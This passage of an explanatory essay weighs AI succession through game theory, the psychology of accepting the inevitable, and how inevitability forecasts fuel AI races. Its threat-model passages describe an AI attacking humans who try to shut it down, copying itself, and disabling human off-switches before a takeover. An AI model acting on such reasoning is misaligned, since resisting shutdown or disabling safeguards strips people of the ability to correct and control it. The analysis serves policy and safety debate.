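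Because of this last danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them any right to copy themselves or keep their activities private. They argue that an AI at this level would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst, rights would postpone the war. They admit that a later war could be worse, because humans might have beaten the earlier, weaker AI.

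Another doubt is whether people would have anything to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer with the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them so that it could spend its own time on something more valuable. But an AI with enough chips, unlike Alice, can copy itself to do the extra work. The argument also doesn't show that people would earn enough to buy food. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them once that work was worth less than their feed. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs ran short of something people need to survive, such as energy, keeping people alive might cost more than their work was worth.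 They also think that giving AIs rights wouldn't save us from one strong enough to win easily.

Rights might also make dangerous AIs harder to control. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that takes up their idea, admits that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment seems risky. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with no humans behind them will lobby politicians and sue people. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* replies that legal personhood can be "thin", like a corporation's right to own property and sue, without including the vote. Withholding the vote limits the danger, though rich corporations influence politics without voting.

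*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry that giving AIs rights would outlaw switching them off. Human rights often conflict, and courts balance them, so a court could allow the shutdown of a dangerous AI. A court that took months would be too slow, but the law could allow an emergency shutdown that a court reviews afterwards. Allowing a shutdown would be much harder under the stronger rights proposed in *Against Coercion* (2026), where an AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its computing resources as inalienably as people own their bodies.

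Companies might object as well. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether anyone could profitably build AIs that have rights. If nobody could, granting rights would slow AI development, so it would also be a form of resistance.

Even if the scheme works, *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that a purely strategic balance is what Kant called an armistice rather than peace. An armistice is much better than a war, but people relying on one would have to keep checking that it still suited both sides.

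None of this requires humans to surrender. Salib and Goldstein argue for coexistence under laws that humans write and enforce, and they say that a ban on building such AIs until they are safe "might be wise, if feasible". Sutton contrasts cooperation with central control, but Salib and Goldstein's scheme relies on both, because humans and AIs can trust each other's contracts only if a court can make whoever breaks one pay.

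### What would delay cost?

Resistance could make succession worse even without violence, because less careful developers may take the lead if the most careful ones stop. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weak one to an agreement that also binds the less careful developers. The objection also assumes that the builder can influence how the successor treats people. If so, that treatment is still undecided, and people have a reason to put pressure on whoever is building the successor.

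A pause could also end in a sudden jump. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for four years, while the world's computing power doubles every year. When the ban ends, a developer can use 16 times as much computing power as before, skipping the intermediate systems that might have shown people what goes wrong. Governments could avoid this by also limiting chip production, or by raising the limit on training runs in stages. Safety researchers would also have had four more years to work on the problem.

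The most direct cost is that people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. There are about 8 billion people, so

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 per cent

A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could easily believe that a well-used year would reduce the risk by that much. But if the year is wasted, or if succession wouldn't kill anyone, the only benefit is another year of human control.

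A permanent ban would do far more harm than a delay, because the losses would keep adding up. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander says that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He still wants scientists to have the time they need to make AI safe.

### How much extra violence is too much?

Suppose resistance lowers the chance of succession from 90 to 70 per cent, but raises the chance that succession, if it happens, is violent from 10 to 20 per cent.

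| | No resistance | Resistance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent succession | 9% | 14% | +5 points |
| Peaceful succession | 81% | 56% | −25 points |
| Humans keep control | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

Resistance makes violent succession more than half as likely again. But it also makes peaceful succession much less likely, and that is a benefit if peaceful succession would be a loss. Measuring both harms against a future in which humans keep control,

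resistance is better if 25 × harm of peaceful succession > 5 × harm of violent succession

So resistance is the better choice unless violent succession is more than five times as bad as peaceful succession.

People could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether to resist. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may think a war that kills billions would be hundreds of times worse than a comfortable life under AI rule. Given these numbers, that person should not resist. Someone who cares mostly about who controls the next million years should resist, because they may think the two outcomes are almost equally bad, since humans permanently lose control in both.

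If succession is certain, however, resistance raises the chance that it will be violent from 10 to 20 per cent, so resistance is worse for anyone who prefers peace to violence. The result is almost the same if succession is nearly certain. If resistance lowered the chance of succession only from 99 to 97 per cent, and violence again rose from 10 to 20 per cent of successions, resistance would be worse if violent succession was more than about 1.2 times as bad as peaceful succession.

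Resistance is also worse if peaceful succession would be no loss, because people risk more violence to prevent something harmless. But this objection holds only if succession would be fine, which successionists have to defend separately.

The result also depends on how people resist. If they could lower the chance of succession to 70 per cent without making succession more likely to turn violent, the chance of violent succession would fall from 9 to 7 per cent, and resistance would reduce both harms. But the table leaves out wars that humans win, and including them would count against resistance.

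### Refusing, slowing, regulating and fighting

Some kinds of resistance are much more likely than others to lead to violence. Sutton, however, attributes both pauses and safety rules to fear, according to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*.

Engineers who refuse to build an AI successor don't attack anyone, and if the AI is never built, it can't fight back. An agreed slowdown is also peaceful, though a government that bombed another country's data centres to enforce one could start a war.

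Regulation is more complicated, because in Salib and Goldstein's model a forced shutdown counts as an attack. A regulator who orders a shutdown could provoke an AI that is strong enough to resist, but so could a company that shuts it down to save money. Either shutdown is safer while AI systems are too weak to fight back, which is a reason to have the rules and the off-switch ready early. Salib and Goldstein also treat regulation as part of keeping the peace, since an AI that owns property can be fined.

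People who took up arms against AI systems that already ran the economy and the armies would be in Denmark's position in 1940, with a high risk of violence and little chance of success. They would probably do better to bargain. The argument against resistance is strongest in this case, but successionists use it against people who are trying to prevent AI systems from gaining that much control.

### The price of announcing surrender

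A promise never to resist could make violence more likely. In Salib and Goldstein's first game, an AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking humans who fight back and 5,000 by attacking humans who don't. If it knows humans will leave it alone whatever it does, it gets 2,000 more by attacking than by keeping the peace.

Surrender would also affect the terms of a peaceful deal. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting, so neither will accept less, and a deal would give humans between 40 and 60 per cent. If humans were sure to lose, the AI could expect 80 per cent from a war and humans could expect nothing, so humans would get at most 20 per cent from a deal. If humans wouldn't fight at all, the AI could take everything without losing any resources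 to war.

For this reason Salib and Goldstein want people to keep some ability to harm AIs' interests. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. But the chip system could go off by accident, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

Developers have less reason to pay for safety tests, or to share their profits, if the public has already promised not to oppose them. Similarly, a trade union would probably get a worse deal if it announced before pay talks that it would never strike.

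People can reassure an AI without surrendering to it. Promising not to attack it as long as it keeps an agreement makes it less necessary for the AI to attack, whereas promising not to resist whatever it does makes attacking easier. Reassurance works only if the AI has more to gain from peace than from war. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, humans lose control to an AI if they trust it when it would gain from fighting.

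At the Toronto panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. One such case is the great auk, a flightless seabird that could do little to defend itself on land. People hunted it to extinction in the nineteenth century for its meat, feathers and oil.

Denmark did better after it surrendered, partly because Germany wanted its farm produce and a quiet occupation. It regained its freedom in 1945 because other countries had kept fighting. If all of humanity surrendered to AI systems, no other countries would be left to fight.

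## Is welcoming the unavoidable wisdom or sour grapes?

People who lose hope of preventing something often come to see it more favorably. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and walks away saying they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do it no harm once it stops wanting them, even though it stopped only because it was convinced it couldn't have them.

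Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, meaning one that someone forms or changes because the alternatives seem out of reach. Similarly, some successionists may think that a future in which humans stay in charge is out of reach, and so decide that it was never worth having.

### Behind the fox's back

Elster had set out the idea a year earlier in an essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with. In adaptive preference, a drive to escape this tension changes a person's wants "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and deliberately try to change what they want. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended this, and Elster doesn't object to it.

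Suppose a manager fails to get a promotion. If she adapts like the fox, she will start to feel that the top job isn't worth having. If she plans her character, she may arrange her life so that she enjoys the free time her present job allows. Elster thinks adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while planning makes them think more of what they can. People who adapt also tend to go too far and become meeker than their situation requires.

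Elster tentatively suggests a condition for telling wisdom from sour grapes. When someone's options shrink, she may become indifferent between two things, but her ranking of them shouldn't reverse. Someone who preferred human control to AI rule when both seemed possible might stop minding which she gets once human control seems impossible. Elster would regard that as Stoic self-mastery. But if she now prefers AI rule, and all she has learned is that she can't have human control, her new preference is sour grapes.

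People can also change their preferences because they learn something. Elster discusses a farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, he will probably still prefer it after moving back to the farm, but if he has only got used to it, his old preference will return. The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge AI succession by asking people afterwards. If people who had lived under AI rule for thirty years said they were content, they might have learned that it was better, or they might have adapted to something they couldn't change. Giving them back control for a while and asking again could help to tell which, but that might be impossible after succession.

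Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never fully explains what is wrong with how the fox comes to believe the grapes are sour. The problem can't be that the process is unconscious, because hunger also arises unconsciously and there is nothing wrong with it. Colburn's answer is that the real explanation has to stay hidden from the fox, which couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if it knew that it believed this only because it couldn't reach them. On this account, a successionist who says "It's coming, so I've decided to like it" isn't deceiving herself, because she is open about her reason. She would still be making a bad argument if she added that succession is therefore good.

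### When adapting is wise

Some adaptation is good for people. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey repeats an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who is otherwise critical of adaptive preferences. Children may wish they could fly, and they are better off when they outgrow the wish.

Breakey also quotes a test from Donald Bruckner, who defends adaptive preferences against Elster. Bruckner thinks such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she came by it. Breakey illustrates this with Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and being made to stop would be a real loss to her.

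This test can fail because people reflect using what they already believe. Breakey takes a case from the Stoic Epictetus, in which girls see that men value them only for pleasure and so put all their hopes in their looks. They might not endorse this choice if they knew what else they could do. A successionist, likewise, may endorse her view on reflection only because she wrongly thinks human control is impossible. So even if she passes Bruckner's test, she still has to find out whether succession is unavoidable.

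The Stoic case for acceptance starts from happiness. Epictetus warned that anyone who desires things outside their control "must necessarily be disappointed". Breakey adds that such desires bring fear and use up time and effort that people could spend on something else. Someone who lies awake every night worrying about AI succession, and can do nothing more about it, would be better off not worrying.

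But the Stoics didn't recommend giving up. Cicero reports their comparison with an archer, who does everything he can to hit the target but counts himself successful if he has shot well, because a gust of wind may still carry the arrow away. People could campaign against AI succession in the same spirit.

The Stoics also believed that a rational and benevolent providence orders the universe, so that whatever happens serves the good of the whole. This gave them a reason to welcome events as well as bear them. A successionist who wants to welcome succession for the same reason needs some equivalent of providence, and inevitability is not evidence of one. Without it, the Stoics' argument is advice about how to live with succession and doesn't show whether succession would be good.

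Breakey adds that an adaptive preference can guide a person's own life but gives her little basis for deciding what other people should be offered. A woman in a repressive country may sensibly stop wanting a career she can't have. But if she concludes that careers are wrong for women, including her daughters, she is making the fox's mistake. Similarly, people who have accepted losing control of their own future have not gained a reason to give up their grandchildren's control over theirs.

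### Peace, surrender and approval

Making peace with succession, ceasing to fight it, and judging it good are three different attitudes that are easily confused. A patient with an incurable disease may make peace with dying and still take every available treatment, because another year is worth having. Another patient may refuse treatment and stay furious to the end, and neither has to think the disease is good.

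Making peace with an outcome, giving up the fight against it, and judging it good require different reasons. It makes sense to make peace with something if being upset about it does no good, and to stop fighting it if the fight would achieve too little to be worth it. An outcome that nobody can prevent often meets both conditions. Judging it good requires reasons based on what it would be like. The laboratory engineer made this distinction when he told Teslo that succession was unstoppable but not what he would have preferred.

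Observers can also mistake resignation for an adaptive preference. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. Breakey objects that this isn't an adaptive preference, because Vasanti still hated the abuse and had only become resigned to it. Many people who say nothing against AI succession may be resigned in the same way, so their silence is poor evidence that they want it.

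### Do people talk themselves into it?

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people rationalise an outcome before it happens. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each version of the survey included a forecast, supposedly from experts who had been right about the last four elections. The forecasts ranged from a 51 to 43 per cent victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a victory for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

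Republicans rated each candidate, Bush or Gore, higher when he seemed more likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush slightly higher as his rose, though the effect for Bush was small enough to be due to chance. Voters who supported neither party showed no such pattern, presumably because they cared less about the result. Party loyalty still affected ratings far more than the forecasts did.

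In a second study, Kay and his co-authors told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students disliked a very large increase less when it was more likely, and they found a very large cut less attractive when it was less likely. When the change was small, its probability made no difference.

Other psychologists had found the opposite reaction, that people want something more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it looks certain. They told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that it would take effect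 if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Compared with the students who read nothing else, those who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was only likely liked them less. Both effects came from students who drove often. In a second experiment with 258 Americans, a ban on using a phone while driving made people care less about being able to do so if it was certain, and more if it had a small chance of failing. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that wanting the forbidden thing more motivates people to fight when they have a chance of winning.

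In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin studied attitudes to real changes just before and after they took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's ban on plastic water bottles and 50 the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably. She found the same kind of shift when Ontario restricted smoking in places such as parks and restaurant patios, and when Donald Trump became president. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she suggests that people feel most stuck with a change when it stops being hypothetical.

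These results are suggestive, but some of the groups were small. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 students per group, and its finding that people resent a merely likely law narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Kay worked on the first two papers and Laurin on the last two, and independent repeats of any of these experiments are hard to find. That matters because psychology experiments often fail when other researchers repeat them. A large 2015 project repeated 100 and got a significant result in only about 36. Laurin's field studies do support the general idea by a different method, and she registered the plan for one of them in advance.

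The findings are also not entirely consistent. When the outcome was likely but not certain, voters warmed to the candidate expected to win, while drivers resented the law expected to pass. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) offers a partial explanation. People in the study reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to think about it.

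None of these experiments tested AI succession. A speed limit is a minor nuisance that a later government can reverse, and Laurin and her co-authors accept that people might not rationalise something sudden or abhorrent, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. The experiments also measured shifts in ratings, and a voter who dislikes a candidate slightly less is still far from welcoming him. The results make it plausible that believing succession is inevitable leads some people to view it more favourably, but they don't show how many successionists came to their view this way.

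### The dragon and the railway

In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), Nick Bostrom imagines a dragon that demands thousands of people to eat every day. Warriors attack it and die, and poisons don't hurt it. Eventually people stop fighting and build a railway to deliver the victims on time. Some argue that the dragon has its place in the natural order and that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. Others say it usefully keeps the population down.

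Then some scientists work out how to make a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. The king's adviser on morality objects that a limited life is a blessing. The people build the missile anyway and kill the dragon, and the king regrets that they didn't start years earlier.

The dragon stands for ageing and death. Bostrom accepts that it made sense to come to terms with ageing when nobody could do anything about it. But he argues that consoling stories become dangerous once people might be able to act, because those who think the dragon is good have no reason to look for a missile. The speakers' arguments were just as bad when the dragon was invincible, but they didn't deprive anyone of a chance to escape then.

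Praise for AI succession could do similar harm if succession turned out to be preventable. But the fable assumes the dragon is bad, and some people defend death for reasons that don't depend on its being unavoidable. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, argued that an endless life would become unbearably dull. An accelerationist could also cite the fable in favour of AI, which might cure ageing. That would be a reason to build capable AI systems, but not to put them in charge.

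### Why might AI builders come to favour succession?

Jan Kulveit applies this kind of psychology to successionists in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that the idea spreads, whether or not it is true, because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, such as grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear of being on the "wrong side of history", and long experience that technology usually makes life better. In a story that removed all this discomfort, the builders would be heroes, history would be on their side and the future would be good.

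According to Kulveit, people assemble such stories from ideas already in circulation. Some of these ideas belittle humanity, as when Faggella writes of "dumb apes forever". Others present AIs as our children, or our replacement as destiny. Nobody has to design the stories, because people pass on the versions that comfort them. Successionism isn't the most common of them. AI developers also tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, or that the risk is low.

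If his account is right, the pressure should be strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI, and should grow as that technology gets nearer. He offers no measurements to test this. One commenter doubted that successionists feel the distress he describes at all, and thought most have never taken the dangers seriously. A cheerful successionist fits both theories, since she may have been cheerful all along or may have talked herself out of being afraid. Someone would have to follow people over several years as their views changed to tell which is true.

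Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more general objection in the comments. He called it "bad form to psychologize one's political opponents" before answering their arguments, and thought somebody could write much the same post about AI safety, whose supporters also get to feel like heroes. Another commenter mentioned the appeal of having a secret insight that everything depends on. Ngo would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an account of why people believe it.

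Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the belief in AI doom, and he conceded that he could have used several examples. He still thinks successionism needs a special explanation, because it doesn't help people predict or do anything, and almost no philosophers endorse it. But an idea can be unpopular with philosophers and still have arguments that deserve an answer. Ngo is right that those answers should come before the diagnosis. Kulveit puts his in a short appendix, so a successionist would have to read a long diagnosis of her motives before reaching any reason to change her mind.

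### What a belief's origin can show

The view could be true even if Kulveit is right about why people hold it. Elster makes the same point about wishful thinking. An employee's longing for a promotion may lead her to believe she is about to get one, and she would believe it whatever the evidence. But she may also have excellent evidence for her belief, and she may be promoted.

How someone came to hold a belief affects how much we can learn from their holding it. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that succession would be good, which is odds of 1 to 4, and you hear that an experienced AI builder favours it. If builders are three times as likely to favour succession when it would be good as when it would be bad, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If they would favour it equally often either way, because doing so eases their consciences, you learn nothing from her opinion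 and should stay at 20 per cent, though you would still have to consider her arguments.

The premise that succession is inevitable may be convenient too. *Overly convenient clusters*, a forum post on the fable, points out that once the fox has found a comfortable way to give up, it will be tempted to conclude that the grapes were out of reach, even though a ladder might have reached them. An engineer who thinks nobody can stop succession has one less reason to leave a well-paid job. That gives her reason to check the premise carefully, but it doesn't make the premise false.

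### Would you still want it if you could stop it?

Elster suggests a way to rule out adaptive preferences. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her desire. Nobody can give successionists that freedom now, but they can imagine it. Suppose people could easily prevent AI succession through an agreement that required almost no sacrifice and still let them have the new medicines and other benefits of AI. Would a successionist still favour succession?

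If she says no, she favours it only because she thinks it is unavoidable. She may be right to make peace with it, but she has admitted that human control would be better. If she says yes, she must have another reason, such as that AI minds would have better lives than ours, which others can assess on its merits. Faggella would presumably say yes, since his case for a worthy successor doesn't depend on inevitability. Musk's answer is harder to guess. He no longer seems to regret that humans may be a bootloader, but that could be either sour grapes or an honest change of mind.

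People may not answer accurately, just as the fox might insist the grapes were sour if asked whether it would want them hanging lower. Breakey thinks people quickly drop this kind of scorn when what they scorned becomes available, so it would be more revealing to see what successionists said if governments agreed on a workable way to keep humans in control. Psychologists could also adapt the tuition experiment. They could randomly assign AI researchers forecasts that put the chance of succession at 20, 50 or 80 per cent, then ask how good succession would be. If the ratings rose with the probability, at least some of the approval would be adaptive.

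Conversely, opponents of succession can ask themselves whether they would still think it bad if it were certain. Some may object more strongly because succession still seems avoidable, like the drivers who resented a speed limit more because they might still escape it. Others who now call succession a catastrophe might begin to see its good side once it became certain.

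## How does belief in inevitability affect attempts to prevent or steer succession?

Believing that AI succession is inevitable can change what people do as well as what they want, and this may affect whether it happens. The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of effect in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, a rumour spreads that a financially sound bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails.

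A self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defined it, is false at first. So if succession happens because people heard it was inevitable and gave up, it was still avoidable when they first heard this. It may not stay avoidable, just as a bank that failed because of a false rumour may not reopen when depositors learn the truth.

A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers would grow poorer. Merton pointed out in 1936 that socialists who spread this prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had described.

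### From 80 per cent to 50

Rivals can start an AI race much as depositors start a run on a bank. In the assurance game described earlier, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With the same payoffs as before, the two choices are worth this much to A:

| A's estimate that B will hold back (q) | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
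| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Suppose each side starts out thinking there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both hold back and get 4. Then a widely read forecast convinces them that nobody can stop the technology and that the other side probably won't try. Each lowers its estimate to 50 per cent, so both race and get 2 instead of 4, even though their technology and aims haven't changed. Each will see the other racing and conclude that the forecast was right.

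The rivals don't have to be fatalists for this to happen. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B's leaders are fatalists who will race whatever A does, then q can't be above 60 per cent, so A races. If B knows that A thinks this, B races too, even if none of its leaders are fatalists.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it believes about the other, so a forecast that the other will race doesn't cause the race. A forecast's effect also depends on what it predicts. Predicting that rivals will build the AI anyway lowers q, the probability each side assigns to the other holding back, while predicting that whoever builds it will lose control of it lowers the value of winning, which makes restraint easier.

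The atomic bomb is a partial example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that powerful new bombs were possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped to bring about the Manhattan Project. But as Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out, Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing. The fear was reasonable in 1939, and holding back would have been disastrous if Germany had built the bomb. But the project continued even after Allied investigators had good evidence, by the end of 1944, that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist who left for that reason.

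### What people use the claim for

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Altman's reasoning may have been sincere, but acting on it added a competitor. More competitors make restraint harder, so founders who join a race to steer it also make it harder to stop.

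Others have used the race to argue against regulation. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that the greatest risk was China winning, and that American AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That might be true of a weapon that obeys its owner, but no country would have won if the superintelligence took control.

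Altman was talking about the technology, and Andreessen and Trump were talking about a rival. None of them was saying that succession is inevitable. If they are right, one actor can't prevent advanced AI on its own, which is as much a reason to seek an agreement with the rival as to race it.

The claim also helps to raise money. The technology researcher boyd (2024) writes in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* that venture capitalists like pitches in which the technology is certain to change the world, and that funders reward critics for equally certain predictions of disaster. The blogger jodi7768 argues in *The inevitability fetish* that AI companies couldn't raise the billions they need without calling AI inevitable, and that the money then makes the prediction more likely to come true. Both writers are giving opinions, and neither measures how much the claim adds to investment. Investors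 might have paid for data centres simply because they expected customers.

Belief in inevitability is also useful for recruiting. The founders of Mechanize wrote in 2025 that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Drago thinks they need people to believe this because so few researchers can advance the field that money alone can't buy progress. He notes that Meta reportedly had to raise its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If researchers are that hard to replace, their choices matter most, even though they are being told that those choices make no difference.

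A gloomy forecast can also support restraint. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which means AI systems designing ever better AI systems without limits. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* quotes him among the warnings that preceded a new call for a ban. The word "unconstrained" makes his forecast conditional on what people allow.

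### One resigned engineer

In an account published in November 2026, Teslo describes a fatalistic engineer at a laboratory who told her that people could no longer stop superintelligence. She writes that he predicted humanity's permanent disempowerment "the way one states a banal fact about tides". Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

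This anecdote about one unnamed man shows that someone can work on a technology he expects to end human control, even though he would prefer another outcome. It doesn't show how common such people are, or whether his fatalism affects what he does. He may stay for the salary, or because he hopes to make the AI benevolent. Laboratories may also end up with more fatalists, because people who think they can stop superintelligence have more reason to leave and campaign against it.

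Some of his counterparts have reached the opposite conclusion about what to do. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His forecast is darker than that of Teslo's acquaintance, but he supports a ban on developing superintelligence, apparently because he thinks people can still change course. His case is also anecdotal, and employees who publicly endorse a ban on their employer's main project are unlikely to be typical.

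Researchers do not seem to have studied whether fatalism about AI reduces political or safety work, but they have measured similar effects in other areas. In 2020 Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in Britain and the United States, giving some of them experts' high or low estimates of how easily the coronavirus spread. The more infectious they believed the virus was, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, presumably because they expected to catch it anyway. In experiments published the same year, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people surer of the result and less likely to vote.

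These results make it plausible that some people would do less about AI if they thought succession was certain. But one person's vote or decision to keep their distance makes little difference. An engineer deciding whether to resign, or a senator deciding whether to sponsor a bill, has far more influence and may think harder. People might also do more if they thought succession was only likely, as with the drivers who resented a speed limit more when it might not pass.

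### When the forecast helps

In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail when the date changed to 2000, because they stored only the last two digits of the year. In response, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs helped prevent the predicted failures, but countries that spent much less also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted.

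Treating AI as a powerful force that is already on its way doesn't have to make people passive. In October 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture that began from the premise that AI was going to transform the world. Technology and Society criticises him for presenting AI as an outside force acting on Americans. But he used the forecast to argue for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and for health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job. Less than a year later, he was trying to ban superintelligence.

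Confidence about the future can help people cooperate. boyd describes research on NASA's scientists and engineers, who plan missions as if a particular future were settled. This helps them work together and keeps them from worrying about whether the money will last. A campaign for an international treaty might benefit from similar confidence. boyd's own advice is to think in probabilities, as a good doctor does, and ask which futures an action makes more or less likely.

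Refusing to believe a well-supported forecast can also do harm. If governments assumed that a ban would hold and prepared for nothing else, a single secret project could leave billions of people without protection.

### Preventing or steering?

Suppose a foundation thinks succession is 80 per cent likely if nobody does anything more, and can spend its budget on either prevention or steering. Steering would make succession a tenth less bad, which is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of the harm that succession would do. Prevention, if it works at all, would make succession 20 percentage points less likely. If b is the foundation's confidence that prevention works, then

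prevention is the better use of the money if 0.2 × b > 0.08, which means b > 40 per cent

A foundation that is 60 per cent confident that succession can be prevented should choose prevention, which is worth 12 points, over steering, which is worth 8. If talk of inevitability lowers its confidence to 20 per cent, prevention is worth only 4 points, so it should switch to steering. The switch doubles the value of its spending if 20 per cent was the right figure, but reduces it by a third if 60 per cent was right. A discouraging forecast is therefore useful if it is accurate, but an exaggerated one does damage even if everyone responds to it sensibly.

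Much useful work can help both to prevent succession and to steer it. Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing could help to enforce a ban, and if the ban failed, they could check whether developers were following safety rules. The two goals conflict most when people try to steer succession by building the technology themselves, as Altman proposed.

Believers in inevitability often talk as if only one future were on offer, but at least five things would still be open.

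Efforts to steer AI depend on timing. Drago notes that climate change became dangerous long after industrialisation began, which gave people time to develop alternatives to coal, but AI may give them less time. He thinks tools that keep workers competitive with machines should be developed before most people lose their jobs, because workers will pay for them only while they still earn wages. People can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he sees no reason why software for attacking computers has to come before software for defending them.

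Developers could still influence the values of the systems that take over. Teslo discusses an essay in which Scott Alexander says he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned with human values. She asks how anyone could ever determine that.

Her question matters less if the handover is reversible. Suppose the best available tests leave a 5 per cent chance that an AI has bad values. A permanent handover then has a 5 per cent chance of putting a bad ruler in charge. If people could take back control in four out of five of those cases, the chance of being stuck with a bad ruler would fall to 1 per cent. They would have to stop the AI from taking that ability away, which may be impossible if the AI is much more capable than they are.

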